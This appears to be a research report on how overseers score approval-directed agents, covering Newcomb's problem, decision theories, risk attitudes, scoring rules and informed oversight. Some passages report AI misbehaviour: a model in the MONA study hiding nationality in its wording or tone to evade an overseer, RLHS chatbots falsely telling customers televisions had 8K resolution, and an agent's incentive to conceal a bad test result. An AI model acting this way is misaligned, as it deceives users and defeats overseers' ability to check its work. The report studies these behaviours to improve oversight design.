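In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, we again assume that the opaque box had an even chance of being full before the agent chose. The overseer sees the money if she scores outcomes, but only the agent's choice if she scores actions.

| Scoring | Agent uses | Overseer uses | Expected score, one box | Expected score, both boxes | Agent takes |
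|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
| Outcome-based | CDT | EDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
| Outcome-based | EDT | CDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| Outcome-based | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| Action-based | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
| Action-based | CDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| Action-based | EDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
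| Action-based | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |

In the first four rows, the score is the number of dollars the agent has made, so the agent chooses as it would without an overseer.

The two mixed pairs under action-based scoring are more surprising. When the agent uses CDT and its overseer uses EDT, the agent takes one box, because doing so causes the overseer to give it a score of 900,000 instead of 101,000. The agent still believes that taking both boxes would earn an extra $1,000, but it is trying to raise its score.

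When the agent uses EDT and its overseer uses CDT, the agent still regards taking one box as a sign that the opaque box is full. But a full box doesn't improve its score, because the overseer will give 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both, whatever the opaque box contains.

### When the overseer sees part of the outcome

An overseer often has some evidence about the outcome but still learns something from the action. Oesterheld says that understanding the two extremes may help with such cases, but he doesn't calculate one, so the arithmetic in the rest of this example is original to this report.

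Suppose the clerk's report is correct with probability q, whatever the box contains and whatever the agent does. The overseer sees the agent's action and hears the report. Let s = 2q − 1, so that s is 0 if the clerk is guessing and 1 if he is always right. When the agent and its overseer use the same decision theory, q makes no difference, so we only need to work out the cases where their theories differ.

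Suppose first that the agent uses CDT and its overseer uses EDT. She combines the report with what the action tells her about the forecast. If the agent takes one box, her probability that the opaque box was full is:

- after a report of "full": 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)) = 0.9(1 + s) / (1 + 0.8s)
- after a report of "empty": 0.9(1 − q) / (0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q) = 0.9(1 − s) / (1 − 0.8s)

Under CDT, the agent expects each report with probability 0.5 whichever action it takes. The average of the two probabilities is (0.9 − 0.72s²) / (1 − 0.64s²). The same calculation for taking both boxes gives (0.1 + 0.08s²) / (1 − 0.64s²). We subtract the second average from the first, multiply by 1,000,000, and take away the $1,000 from the clear box. One-boxing then leads by

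1,000,000 × 0.8(1 − s²) / (1 − 0.64s²) − 1,000.

This is positive unless s is extremely close to 1. The agent takes both boxes only if q exceeds about 0.99989.

Now suppose that the agent uses EDT and its overseer uses CDT. She ignores what the action suggests about the forecast, so her probability that the box was full is q after a report of "full" and 1 − q after a report of "empty". The agent treats its own choice as evidence about which report she will hear. It expects "full" with probability 0.5 + 0.4s if it takes one box and 0.5 − 0.4s if it takes both. Her probability that the box was full will therefore average 0.5 + 0.4s² in the first case and 0.5 − 0.4s² in the second, and one-boxing leads by

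800,000s² − 1,000.

For q of at least 0.5, the agent takes one box once q exceeds about 0.518.

The table shows one-boxing's lead, rounded to the nearest unit, for several values of q. A negative number means the agent takes both boxes.

| Clerk's accuracy q | Agent uses CDT, overseer uses EDT | Agent uses EDT, overseer uses CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 799,000 | −1,000 |
| 0.51 | 798,885 | −680 |
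| 0.6 | 787,177 | 31,000 |
| 0.8 | 664,281 | 287,000 |
| 0.99 | 81,212 | 767,320 |
| 0.999 | 7,817 | 795,803 |
| 0.9999 | −112 | 798,680 |
| 1 | −1,000 | 799,000 |

The first row matches the results for action-based scoring, and the last matches those for outcome-based scoring. Between the two thresholds, an agent takes one box if either it or its overseer uses EDT, so neither the agent's theory nor the overseer's always governs.

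This happens because the million is so much larger than the $1,000. For a CDT agent with an EDT overseer, taking one box raises the overseer's estimate of the chance that the box was full. Even a very small increase is worth more than $1,000, so the agent prefers both boxes only if the clerk is almost infallible. For an EDT agent with a CDT overseer, taking one box makes a favourable report slightly more likely, so the agent prefers one box even if the clerk does little better than guess.

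With smaller prizes, the thresholds move closer together and eventually cross:

| Prize in the opaque box | CDT agent, EDT overseer: takes both boxes if q exceeds | EDT agent, CDT overseer: takes one box if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.99989 | 0.518 |
| $10,000 | 0.988 | 0.677 |
| $2,000 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| $1,500 | 0.799 | 0.956 |

At $2,000 the thresholds are equal. The overseer's theory governs if the clerk is right less than 89.5% of the time, and the agent's theory governs if the clerk is right more often than that. At $1,500, each mixed pair takes both boxes if the clerk is right between 79.9% and 95.6% of the time.

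To tell which theory governs the agent's behaviour, a designer therefore has to know the stakes as well as whether the overseer relies more on the action or on her observation. With the standard prize, a CDT overseer's theory doesn't govern an EDT agent if she has even a weak clue about the opaque box, but an EDT overseer's theory governs a CDT agent unless she is almost certain of the box's contents.

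### When to give the score

Based on these results, Oesterheld advises that if a designer wants the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent's behaviour, the overseer must give the score before she observes anything new about the world. She can still use everything she knew before the agent acted. If the designer wants her to consider both the action and its results, the agent and the overseer should use the same decision theory.

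Scoring early makes the scores less accurate. Suppose the overseer uses the conditional formula and the agent takes one box. She gives a score of 900,000, although the agent has made either $1,000,000 or nothing. Her score is too low by 100,000 nine times in ten and too high by 900,000 otherwise, so it is off by 180,000 on average. Her score would have been exact if she had waited to see the money.

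Oesterheld adds that less accurate scores may slow the agent's learning. But if the overseer's estimate is right on average, the agent can learn from one score of 900,000 what it would otherwise have to work out from many results of 1,000,000 and 0. As *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out, rewards based on real events are also often delayed and noisy, and a lucky guess may turn out right when a well-supported forecast turns out wrong.

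But an overseer who never sees the results can't correct a mistaken estimate. *Future-as-Label* (2026) makes this criticism of using language models to judge predictions. A judge with only the predictor's information can pass on its own biases, whereas the actual outcome provides new evidence.

Two recent experiments suggest that rewarding an agent by estimates instead of outcomes can reduce its performance only slightly. In *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), researchers trained a small language model using only a learned estimate of how good each action was. It performed only marginally worse than a model trained on outcomes. The estimate was learned from earlier attempts whose results were already known, which is consistent with Oesterheld's advice because that advice allows the overseer to use old observations.

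In *DRACO* (2026), a model that graded its own attempts without seeing the test results completed 81.1% of the tasks in one app-use benchmark, compared with 80.0% for a model that learned from the test results. This is weaker evidence about action-based scoring, because the grader read a record of the whole attempt, and such records normally include the apps' responses.

Safety can also be a reason to score before seeing results. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent agents from earning high scores through multi-step plans that their overseers didn't understand. They trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. They had constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer.

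With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording and use it in the decision. It didn't do this when the researchers rewarded each step separately and an overseer judged the rewriting without seeing the decision. When they instead scored the rewriting by how well a fixed copy of the model then made the decision, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary.

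Farquhar and colleagues accept that making an agent depend on its overseer's approval has a drawback. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of that move in advance, so such an agent would have had difficulty learning it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem with early scores. They trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the chatbots straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but the customers' actual utility fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When customers saw a simulation of what would happen after their purchase before giving a rating, their utility rose. The chatbots could see product features that the customers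 couldn't, so the customers didn't meet Oesterheld's condition that the overseer know everything the agent knows.

Simulated results may offer a compromise, because an overseer can use them without observing anything new about the real world. But whoever builds a simulation of Newcomb's problem must choose how it fills the opaque box, and that choice determines the decision theory. If the simulation fills the box in 90% of the runs where the agent takes one box and 10% of those where it takes both, the average scores match the conditional formula. If it fills the box in half the runs whatever the agent does, they match the causal formula.

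### Does approval avoid locking in a decision theory?

Christiano claimed that approval-directed agents would avoid locking in a bad decision theory or other early choices, such as prior probabilities. Oesterheld notes that Christiano mentioned that the overseer's decision theory dominates but didn't prove it.

Oesterheld's result supports the claim about decision theory if scoring is action-based. If an overseer who has been using the conditional formula comes to accept CDT and switches to the causal formula, her agent switches from taking one box to taking both, whichever of the two theories it uses. Scoring is action-based in Christiano's own proposal, since his overseer looks only at the action.

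The claim fails when the overseer scores outcomes. Once the overseer has seen the money, the two formulas give the same score, so switching between them has no effect. The agent keeps following its own decision theory, as a goal-directed machine would. Christiano also expected an approval-directed agent to improve its own decision-making if its overseer wanted it to. But if the agent can rewrite itself and the overseer scores the results, the agent will use its existing theory to decide whether to do so.

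Between these extremes, lock-in depends on which theory the agent starts with. With the standard prize and a clerk who is right 80% of the time, a CDT agent takes one box if its overseer uses the conditional formula and both if she uses the causal one, so her choice of formula still affects its behaviour. An EDT agent takes one box under either formula. To get it to take both, she has to give the score before the clerk reports.

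## Testing whether the score must be an expected utility

The results about whose decision theory governs the agent all rest on the law of total expectation, which says that the average of one's later estimates equals one's present estimate. Oesterheld remarks that this makes the results hard to extend to other decision theories, because the law applies only if the agent and its overseer both compute some form of expected utility. EDT and CDT both do, but some overseers care most about the worst possible outcome, and some agents dislike taking risks with their scores.

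The problem arises even without a predictor. Suppose an agent can choose A, which gives a utility of 100 or 0 with equal probability, or B, which gives 40 for certain. These are utilities, so they already account for any ordinary dislike of risking money or time. The agent maximises its expected score. The overseer can score the act before she learns its result, or she can wait and score the result.

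### Scoring the act or the result

An overseer who uses expected utility gives A a score of 50 if she scores the act. If she waits for the outcome, she gives 100 or 0, which average 50. B scores 40 either way, so the agent chooses A in both cases.

Now suppose the overseer follows a worst-case rule, which values a gamble at the lowest utility it could give. If she scores the act, A gets 0 and B gets 40, so the agent chooses B. If she waits for the outcome, no uncertainty remains, so the worst case is what happened. A then gets 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 50, and the agent chooses A. The agent's choice therefore depends on when the overseer applies her rule.

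The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a less extreme rule, risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two possible results, its value is

lower utility + r(p) × (higher utility − lower utility),

where p is the chance of the better result and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance counts as a quarter, and A is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25.

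| Overseer's rule | A, scored as an act | A, average score for the result | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Worst case | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 25 | 50 | 40 |

Under the p² rule, partial information gives A an intermediate average score. Suppose a clerk tells the overseer how A turned out and is right 75% of the time. The overseer scores A at 56.25 after good news and 6.25 after bad news, an average of 31.25, so the agent still chooses B. It chooses A if the clerk is right more than about 88.7% of the time. Under the worst-case rule, A scores 0 after either report unless the clerk is always right.

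Only expected utility avoids this dependence for every gamble. If the overseer waits for the result x of a gamble and then gives it the score V(x), the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of V. This ranking always matches the overseer's own only if she also ranks gambles by the expected value of V, which makes V a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for her preferences.

In Newcomb's problem, the worst-case rule can lead to the same choice under EDT and CDT. Taking one box yields nothing at worst, while taking both yields at least $1,000. An overseer who sees only the action and scores it by its worst case therefore makes the agent take both boxes, whichever theory she or the agent uses to assign probabilities. If she waits and scores the money, an agent that follows EDT takes one box, as before.

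If the agent and its overseer both use the worst-case rule, the timing of the score no longer matters, because the lowest of several lowest values is the lowest value overall. This property replaces the law of total expectation, but the p² rule has no equivalent. If the agent also weights its chances by p², A is worth 25 to it when the overseer scores either the act or the result, but only 6.25 + 0.25 × (56.25 − 6.25) = 18.75 when she scores after hearing the clerk. An agent with a certain 20 as its alternative would choose A in the first two cases and refuse it in the third.

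### An agent that dislikes risky scores

An overseer may use expected utility even if her agent doesn't maximise its expected score. Oesterheld notes that some reinforcement learning researchers have proposed other targets, including risk-averse ones. For example, an agent might value a score of R at √R, so that each extra point matters less to it than the one before.

If the overseer rewards the agent with the utility achieved, A is worth 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5 to this agent and B is worth √40, or about 6.3, so it chooses B, although A has the higher expected utility. If she rewards the agent with the expected utility of the act, A is worth √50, or about 7.1, and B is still worth 6.3, so the agent chooses A.

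Scoring the act protects the overseer because the agent knows exactly what score each act will get. Any agent that prefers a higher score to a lower one therefore ranks the acts as the overseer does, however much it dislikes risk.

The protection can fail when the agent is unsure what the score will be. With a clerk who is right 75% of the time, A scores 75 or 25, a gamble worth 6.8 to the agent, so it still chooses A. At 90%, A scores 90 or 10, and the agent is indifferent between A and B. With a more accurate clerk, it chooses B. Scoring early doesn't help if the uncertainty is about the overseer herself. Suppose A has a known result, but only she knows whether she values it at 100 or at 0. The agent faces the same gamble as before and chooses B, even though she sees only the act.

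The overseer could also correct for the agent's attitude to risk. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, describes Robert Winkler's 1969 suggestion of applying the inverse of the agent's utility function to the payment. Here the agent values a payment at its square root, so the overseer would pay the square of the utility. A would then pay 10,000 or 0, which the agent values at 100 or 0, and B would pay 1,600, which it values at 40, so it chooses A.

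Winkler's correction requires the overseer to know the agent's utility function, and that isn't enough if the agent also distorts probabilities. Carvalho studied payments for probability estimates and showed that such an agent reports its distorted weights instead of its beliefs. For example, an agent that weights chances by p² and is 80% sure of rain would report 64%. An overseer who knows the weighting function can work backwards from the report to the agent's belief.

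### Payment in lottery tickets

Economists have the same difficulty with people, because many theories are easiest to test on subjects who are neutral about risk. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed paying people in lottery tickets. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf proposed the idea independently and used it in an experiment in 1979.

Each ticket might add one percentage point to the subject's chance of winning a fixed prize. Only two results are possible, so it doesn't matter how quickly his marginal utility of money falls. If the prize is worth v to him and losing is worth 0, then R tickets are worth v × R/100. If he receives the utilities as tickets, A gives him a 50% chance of the prize and B gives him 40%, so he should choose A.

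According to *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Oechssler and Sofianos, 2019), the method needs only two assumptions: the subject prefers a higher chance of the prize, and he treats a chance of a chance as the single chance it amounts to. He doesn't have to maximise expected utility. For example, someone who weights a chance p as p² values A at 0.25v and B at 0.16v, so he also chooses A. An overseer could reward a machine this way by scaling utility from 0 to 1, then giving a score of 1 with probability equal to the utility and a score of 0 otherwise.

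People don't respond as the theory predicts. In *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995) paid one group in tickets and another in money. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality, and the gap grew when subjects could easily look up the average value of each option. After these results, experimenters largely stopped using the method.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, revived the binary lottery procedure with a simpler test that did not depend on how subjects behave in games. Their subjects were generally risk averse when they played for money, and playing for lottery tickets instead moved them significantly towards risk neutrality.

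Oechssler and Sofianos then tested 119 people in Heidelberg, using tokens that each gave a 1% chance of €5. In one task, subjects chose among four coin-toss gambles. 34% took the one with the highest average number of tokens, and most of the others chose a safer one. In a second task, a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, only 17% switched to the riskier one where a risk-neutral person would. Of the 110 people with usable answers, 11 were risk-neutral in both tasks. The subjects' choices in the second task didn't differ significantly from those of 947 people who had played for money in the same laboratory. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, added a statistical model of the choices and found modest evidence of a slight shift towards neutrality.

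A related method pays for predictions. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui give the subject a fixed prize if the error in his prediction is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. In theory he should report honestly whatever his attitude to risk. But Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found that when they explained the incentives clearly, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. People were more truthful when they weren't given the numerical details of the incentives. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) also let people choose among the sets of incentives, and most didn't choose the one that is best in theory.

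Oechssler and Sofianos mention a more promising approach, which is to pay people the average of many draws from the gamble they choose. In one such experiment, most subjects behaved as if they were risk-neutral. This average is close to the gamble's expected value, so the method resembles scoring the act. It removes most of the risk from the payment instead of trying to change how people respond to risk.

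### Selling the expert shares

An overseer might want her agent to predict the outcome of its act as well as choose it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a principal who asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its outcome. She always follows the recommendation, so in effect the expert chooses the action. She observes the outcome and pays him by a rule she announced in advance. The rule is proper if recommending the best action and honestly predicting its outcome always maximizes his expected pay.

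Rewarding the expert only for accurate predictions doesn't work. The quadratic scoring rule, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts, gives a score of twice the probability that the expert assigned to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all his probabilities. It encourages honest forecasts of events that nobody controls, but here an honest expert scores 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 if he recommends B and 2 × 0.5 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 if he recommends A. He recommends B because its result is easier to predict.

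Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this problem is general. Apart from the recommendation, a proper rule can give the expert a positive reason to be honest only about the expected utility of the recommended action. If the principal will observe private evidence before she acts, the rule can also give him a reason to predict that evidence honestly. It can't give him a positive reason to reveal how variable the results are or how likely a particular outcome is.

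They then characterise all the proper rules. Suppose the principal has no private evidence. Let m be the expected utility that the expert reports and y the utility achieved. Aside from some edge cases, a rule s is proper if and only if it has the form

s(m, y) = f(m) × (y − m) + F(m),

where F is a convex function, meaning that it is straight or curves upwards, and f(m) is its slope at m, which must never be negative.

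To see why such a rule works, suppose the recommended action's true expected utility is μ and the expert reports m. His expected payment is f(m) × (μ − m) + F(m), which is the height at μ of the line that touches the curve F at m. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so the most he can expect to earn is F(μ), which he gets by reporting m = μ. Since F never slopes downwards, he also can't gain by recommending an action with a lower μ. If the slope is always positive, he loses by doing so.

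In Oesterheld and Conitzer's interpretation, the principal sells shares in her project to the expert. Each share pays one dollar for every unit of utility she achieves, and f(m) is the number of shares he buys when he reports m. The price rises as he buys more, so he stops when the next share would cost more than he expects it to pay. The principal can therefore infer the project's expected utility from his purchases, and owning shares makes him want the project to succeed.

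For example, let F(m) = m²/2, so that f(m) = m and the payment is m × y − m²/2. Apart from a constant, this is the simplest rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer give for eliciting both the recommendation and its expected utility. An expert who reports 50 buys 50 shares. The first share costs almost nothing, the last costs about $50, and all 50 together cost $1,250.

| Recommendation and report | Payment if the result is 100 | Payment if the result is 40 | Payment if the result is 0 | Expected payment |
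|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reporting 50 | 3,750 | – | −1,250 | 1,250 |
| A, reporting 60 | 4,200 | – | −1,800 | 1,200 |
| A, reporting 40 | 3,200 | – | −800 | 1,200 |
| B, reporting 40 | – | 800 | – | 800 |

The expert does best by recommending A and reporting 50. An overseer who rewards her agent with the utility achieved uses an even simpler proper rule, which gives the agent exactly one share for free. The agent then has a reason to choose well, but no reason to report what it expects.

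The slope f(m) can't be negative because a negative number of shares would be a bet against the project. An expert who had shorted one share would expect to lose 50 from A and only 40 from B, so he would recommend B. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly conclude that a principal who consults several experts can't let any of them profit from her failure, unless their information is of a special kind.

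All of this assumes that the expert maximises his expected payment. Suppose instead that he values a total payment of R at √R, and that we add a fixed fee of 1,250 so that an honest expert never loses money. Recommending B and reporting 40 is then worth 45.3 to him. Recommending A is worth at most 45.0, even if he lowers his report to about 31 to reduce the risk, so he recommends B.

### Recommendations without expected utility

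Oesterheld and Conitzer's principal maximises expected utility. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, allow many other preferences. Their expert also recommends an action and predicts its result, and he again maximises his expected payment. But the principal can have any preferences between probability distributions over outcomes. If she has at least two actions available, she can design payments that always lead him to recommend the one she would most prefer, given what he knows, if and only if some function G meets three conditions:

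- Whenever she prefers one distribution to another, G is higher for the one she prefers.
- G is convex, so that a mixture of two distributions never has a higher value than the average of their values, weighted in the same proportions.
- At every distribution, some flat surface touches G from below.

The expert's payment for an outcome is the height at that outcome of the flat surface that touches G at his prediction. If he predicts honestly, his expected payment equals G for the action he recommends, so he recommends the action with the highest G.

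Expected utility meets these conditions, but so does Buchak's rule with p². When the possible utilities are 0, 40 and 100, the rule gives

G = 40 × (chance of at least 40)² + 60 × (chance of 100)².

This is 25 for A and 40 for B. If the expert recommends A and predicts honestly, his payment is 75 when the result is 100 and −25 when it is 0, an average of 25. If he recommends B, he gets 40. He therefore recommends B, as the principal wishes, even though she pays him after seeing the result.

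Earlier, waiting for the result made the agent switch to A. But now the payment depends on a prediction as well as on what happened. If the expert recommends A and pretends that 100 is certain, he gets 100 or −100, which average 0.

This principal can also learn more than a principal who maximises expected utility. Chen and colleagues show that if G curves upwards in every direction, the expert has a strict incentive to report the whole distribution honestly. The p² rule has this property, but expected utility doesn't, because it ranks any two distributions with the same expected utility equally.

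The worst-case rule falls outside the class. Suppose some scheme paid the expert more for recommending a certain 100 than for recommending a certain 40. He could recommend an act that gives 0 with a tiny probability and 100 otherwise, but predict a certain 100. If the probability is small enough, his expected payment hardly changes, so he would rather recommend this act than the certain 40, although the worst-case rule requires the certain 40. Convexity also excludes a principal who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either of them.

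Asking for predictions about every action is harder, because the principal observes the result of only one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays him for improving the forecast of the investment it makes. If he is honest, it invests in wind, and he earns 0 because he hasn't changed the wind forecast. If he claims that wind has no chance of profit, it invests in solar, and he expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

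Chen and colleagues avoid such lies by making the company choose at random, with some chance of each action, but it must then sometimes take an action it knows is bad. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) suggests judging the recommendation against an external outcome that the principal will observe whether or not she follows the advice. That method can't be used when only the chosen action produces evidence.

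So an overseer can get the act she prefers without using expected utility. She can score the act before she learns anything new, if the agent knows what the score will be. Or, if her preferences are in Chen and colleagues' class and the agent maximises its expected score, she can make the score depend on the agent's prediction. She needs expected utility if she wants to score by her own valuation of whatever she has learned, without the agent's choice depending on how much she has learned. Oesterheld's overseer scores in this way, and his proofs for the mixed pairs of agent and overseer need the same property.

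### Changing one's mind halfway

According to a long-standing argument, an overseer should give up the worst-case rule or risk-weighting because people who reject expected utility can't keep to their own plans.

Suppose an overseer weights a chance p by p². A coin will be tossed, and she gets 100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she chooses between A, a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, and B, a sure 40. Before the toss, planning to take A gives her a 75% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, which is worth 0.75² × 100 = 56.25. Planning to take B gives her 100 or 40 with equal chance, which is worth 40 + 0.5² × 60 = 55. So she plans to take A. But if the coin lands tails, A is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 and B is worth 40, so she takes B. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent, because she abandons her plan after learning only that the coin landed tails, which the plan already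 covered.

She would give up as much as 1.25 units of utility to have the choice taken away from her, like the ticket-holder in Gustafsson's money pump for independence. An overseer who maximises expected utility prefers A both before and after the toss.

The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of example into a general argument in 1988. He assumed that a person's later choices should agree with her earlier plans, and that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Together, these assumptions lead to expected utility. They also rule out the change of mind above, because the overseer's preference between A and B could not depend on what heads would have paid.

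In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejected the second assumption. He argued that a risk someone has already borne may affect how she feels about what remains, much as something she has already consumed may affect what she wants next. After tails, the overseer should still count the 100 that she might have won on heads. She then compares 56.25 with 55 and takes A, as she planned.

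Machina's approach makes her consistent but complicates scoring. She could no longer score an act by its possible results alone, and two agents facing the same choice between A and B might deserve different scores because of gambles that had already been settled. If she applied the idea fully, she would keep counting the result A could have had but didn't, even after seeing its actual result. A would then get 25 either way, which solves the timing problem only because she ignores what she has observed.

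Edward McClennen also rejected the second assumption. He thought a rational person could choose a plan and carry it out because she had chosen it. A more cautious approach, called consistent planning, keeps the second assumption and gives up the first. The overseer predicts her own later choices and picks the best plan that she will follow. Here, she accepts that she will take B after tails. Her later choices then don't surprise her, but she may still pay to remove an option.

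Buchak's defence is more ambitious, because she offers her theory as an account of ideal rationality and not merely as a description of how people behave. Briggs (2015) explains in *Risk and Rationality* that this rival account lets people differ in their attitudes to risk as well as in their utilities and probabilities. Ahmed adds in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts expected utility as one rational way to choose but denies that it is the only one. Her theory permits the choices that Allais described. Both of the usual preferences fit if r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

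Rachael Briggs and Richard Pettigrew both argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Briggs thinks that people who follow Buchak's theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions, while Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can represent their preferences after all. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that neither argument succeeds. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), she also answers critics who question how her theory handles Allais's choices and Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

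Thoma's (2019) objection in *Risk aversion and the long run* matters more for an agent with many decisions ahead of it. She argues that, on common assumptions about planning, rational people choose according to their attitudes to long courses of action rather than to single gambles, and that Buchak's theory then recommends almost the same choices as expected utility. If its defenders relax those assumptions, she says, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

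Under the p² rule, a single A, the gamble between 100 and 0, is worth 25, compared with 40 for B. But good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many independent gambles. Taking A 100 times is worth about 4,720 under the same rule, or 47 per gamble, while taking B every time is worth 4,000. With eight gambles, always taking A is already better than always taking B. An overseer who weights risks this way, and whose agent will face many small, independent gambles, would therefore lose little by scoring each one by its expected utility. She has more reason to object when one gamble is much larger than the rest, or when they are all likely to fail together.

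## Checking the assumptions about the agent and the overseer

Even if the overseer scores by expected utility and the agent maximises its expected score, the agent may not behave as the table of eight combinations predicts. The proofs behind that table also make assumptions about what the agent and its overseer know and believe, and about how an action can affect the score.

### What the overseer knows

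Suppose a patient can have treatment X or treatment Y, and utility is 1 if he recovers and 0 if he doesn't. The overseer thinks X has an 80% chance of working and Y has a 60% chance. The agent also has a test result, which the overseer hasn't seen, that lowers X's chance to 30% for this patient and doesn't affect Y's.

If the overseer scores the choice, X gets 0.8 and Y gets 0.6, so the agent chooses X, although it knows that Y is twice as likely to work. If she waits and scores the result, the agent expects 0.3 from X and 0.6 from Y, so it chooses Y.

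Oesterheld rules out such cases by assuming that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and refers to Christiano's 2016 essay *Adequate oversight*. His proofs need this assumption whenever they use the law of total expectation. The agent uses all its information to work out its average score, including the test result t, so the overseer's estimates have to include t as well:

E[U | a, t] = Σ P(er, o | a, t) × E[U | er, a, o, t].

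An overseer who hasn't seen the test leaves t out of the last term, so the two sides may differ. For X, they are 0.3 and 0.8.

Christiano distinguishes between scoring with hindsight, after seeing some of an action's consequences, and scoring without it. Hindsight makes the overseer's ignorance less important. For example, if she scores the treatment after an examination to see whether the patient has recovered, the agent switches from X to Y if the examination is right more than about 86% of the time. But hindsight also gives the agent's decision theory more influence. So if a designer wants the overseer's theory to govern, the overseer has to score early, when it matters most that she knows what the agent knows.

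Hindsight also helps only if the overseer can recognise a good result. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent defends a computer system, and its user rewards it when there seems to have been no attack. The user may see every bit that crosses the network and still not recognise an attack that the agent understands.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states a weaker condition than complete knowledge. If the score is an "efficient" estimate relative to the agent, meaning that the agent can't predict which way the score will be wrong, then the agent's best way to maximise the score is also its best way to maximise U. The overseer therefore doesn't need information that has no bearing on U. But Arbital warns that even an overseer who is smarter than her agent may not meet this condition, because she may lack something specific that the agent has learned.

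Comparing average scores with average results may not reveal the problem. Suppose one patient in six has the bad test result, and X works for 90% of the others. X then works for 80% of all patients, as the overseer thinks. An agent that always chooses X gets an average score of 0.8, and 80% of its patients recover, so the overseer's scores look accurate. If the agent gave Y to the patients with the bad test result, 85% of its patients would recover. To find the error, the designer has to group the cases by what the agent could see and check whether any of that information predicts the difference between score and result.

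The agent could fix this by showing its overseer the test result. But if it can choose whether to do so, and she scores the choice, it has a reason to hide a bad result, because X scores 0.8 if she hasn't seen that result and 0.3 if she has. If she knows that the agent always runs the test, she can infer a bad result when it shows her nothing. Otherwise, the designer should send the agent's inputs to her directly.

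### Different beliefs from the same evidence

Sharing evidence isn't enough if the agent and its overseer interpret it differently. Oesterheld uses a single probability distribution P for both of them. If we write P_A for the agent's probabilities and E_O for the overseer's expected values, the expected score under action-based scoring is

Σ P_A(er | a) × E_O[U | er, a]

for an agent that uses EDT and an overseer who uses the conditional formula. The agent's probabilities matter only for predicting her private information. Her beliefs determine everything else. If she sees the outcome in full, the score is simply U, so the agent relies on its own beliefs about what will happen.

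Suppose that the agent and the overseer both use EDT in Newcomb's problem, but one thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time and the other thinks it is guessing. Before the choice, both still think the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty.

| Who trusts the predictor | Overseer sees | Expected score, one box | Expected score, both boxes | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | Only the action | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
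| Only the agent | The money | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| Only the overseer | Only the action | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| Only the overseer | The money | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |

When the agent and the overseer share a distribution and a decision theory, it makes no difference what the overseer observes. Here it does, because their distributions differ even though both use EDT. Oesterheld advises aligning the two decision theories if the overseer will look at both the action and the world, but this works only if their beliefs agree too. The first row could also mislead a designer into thinking that CDT governs the agent's behaviour, when the cause is the overseer's opinion of the predictor.

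Christiano's hope that approval-directed agents would avoid locking in bad prior probabilities also depends on what the overseer scores. If she scores only the action, she can change the agent's behaviour by revising her own priors, but if she scores the outcome in full, revising her priors has no effect and the agent keeps using its own.

To check for such differences, a designer can give the agent and the overseer the same evidence and ask each for the probability of the same event. If they disagree, the designer should first look for evidence that only one of them has. Any remaining disagreement comes from their priors or from how they update.

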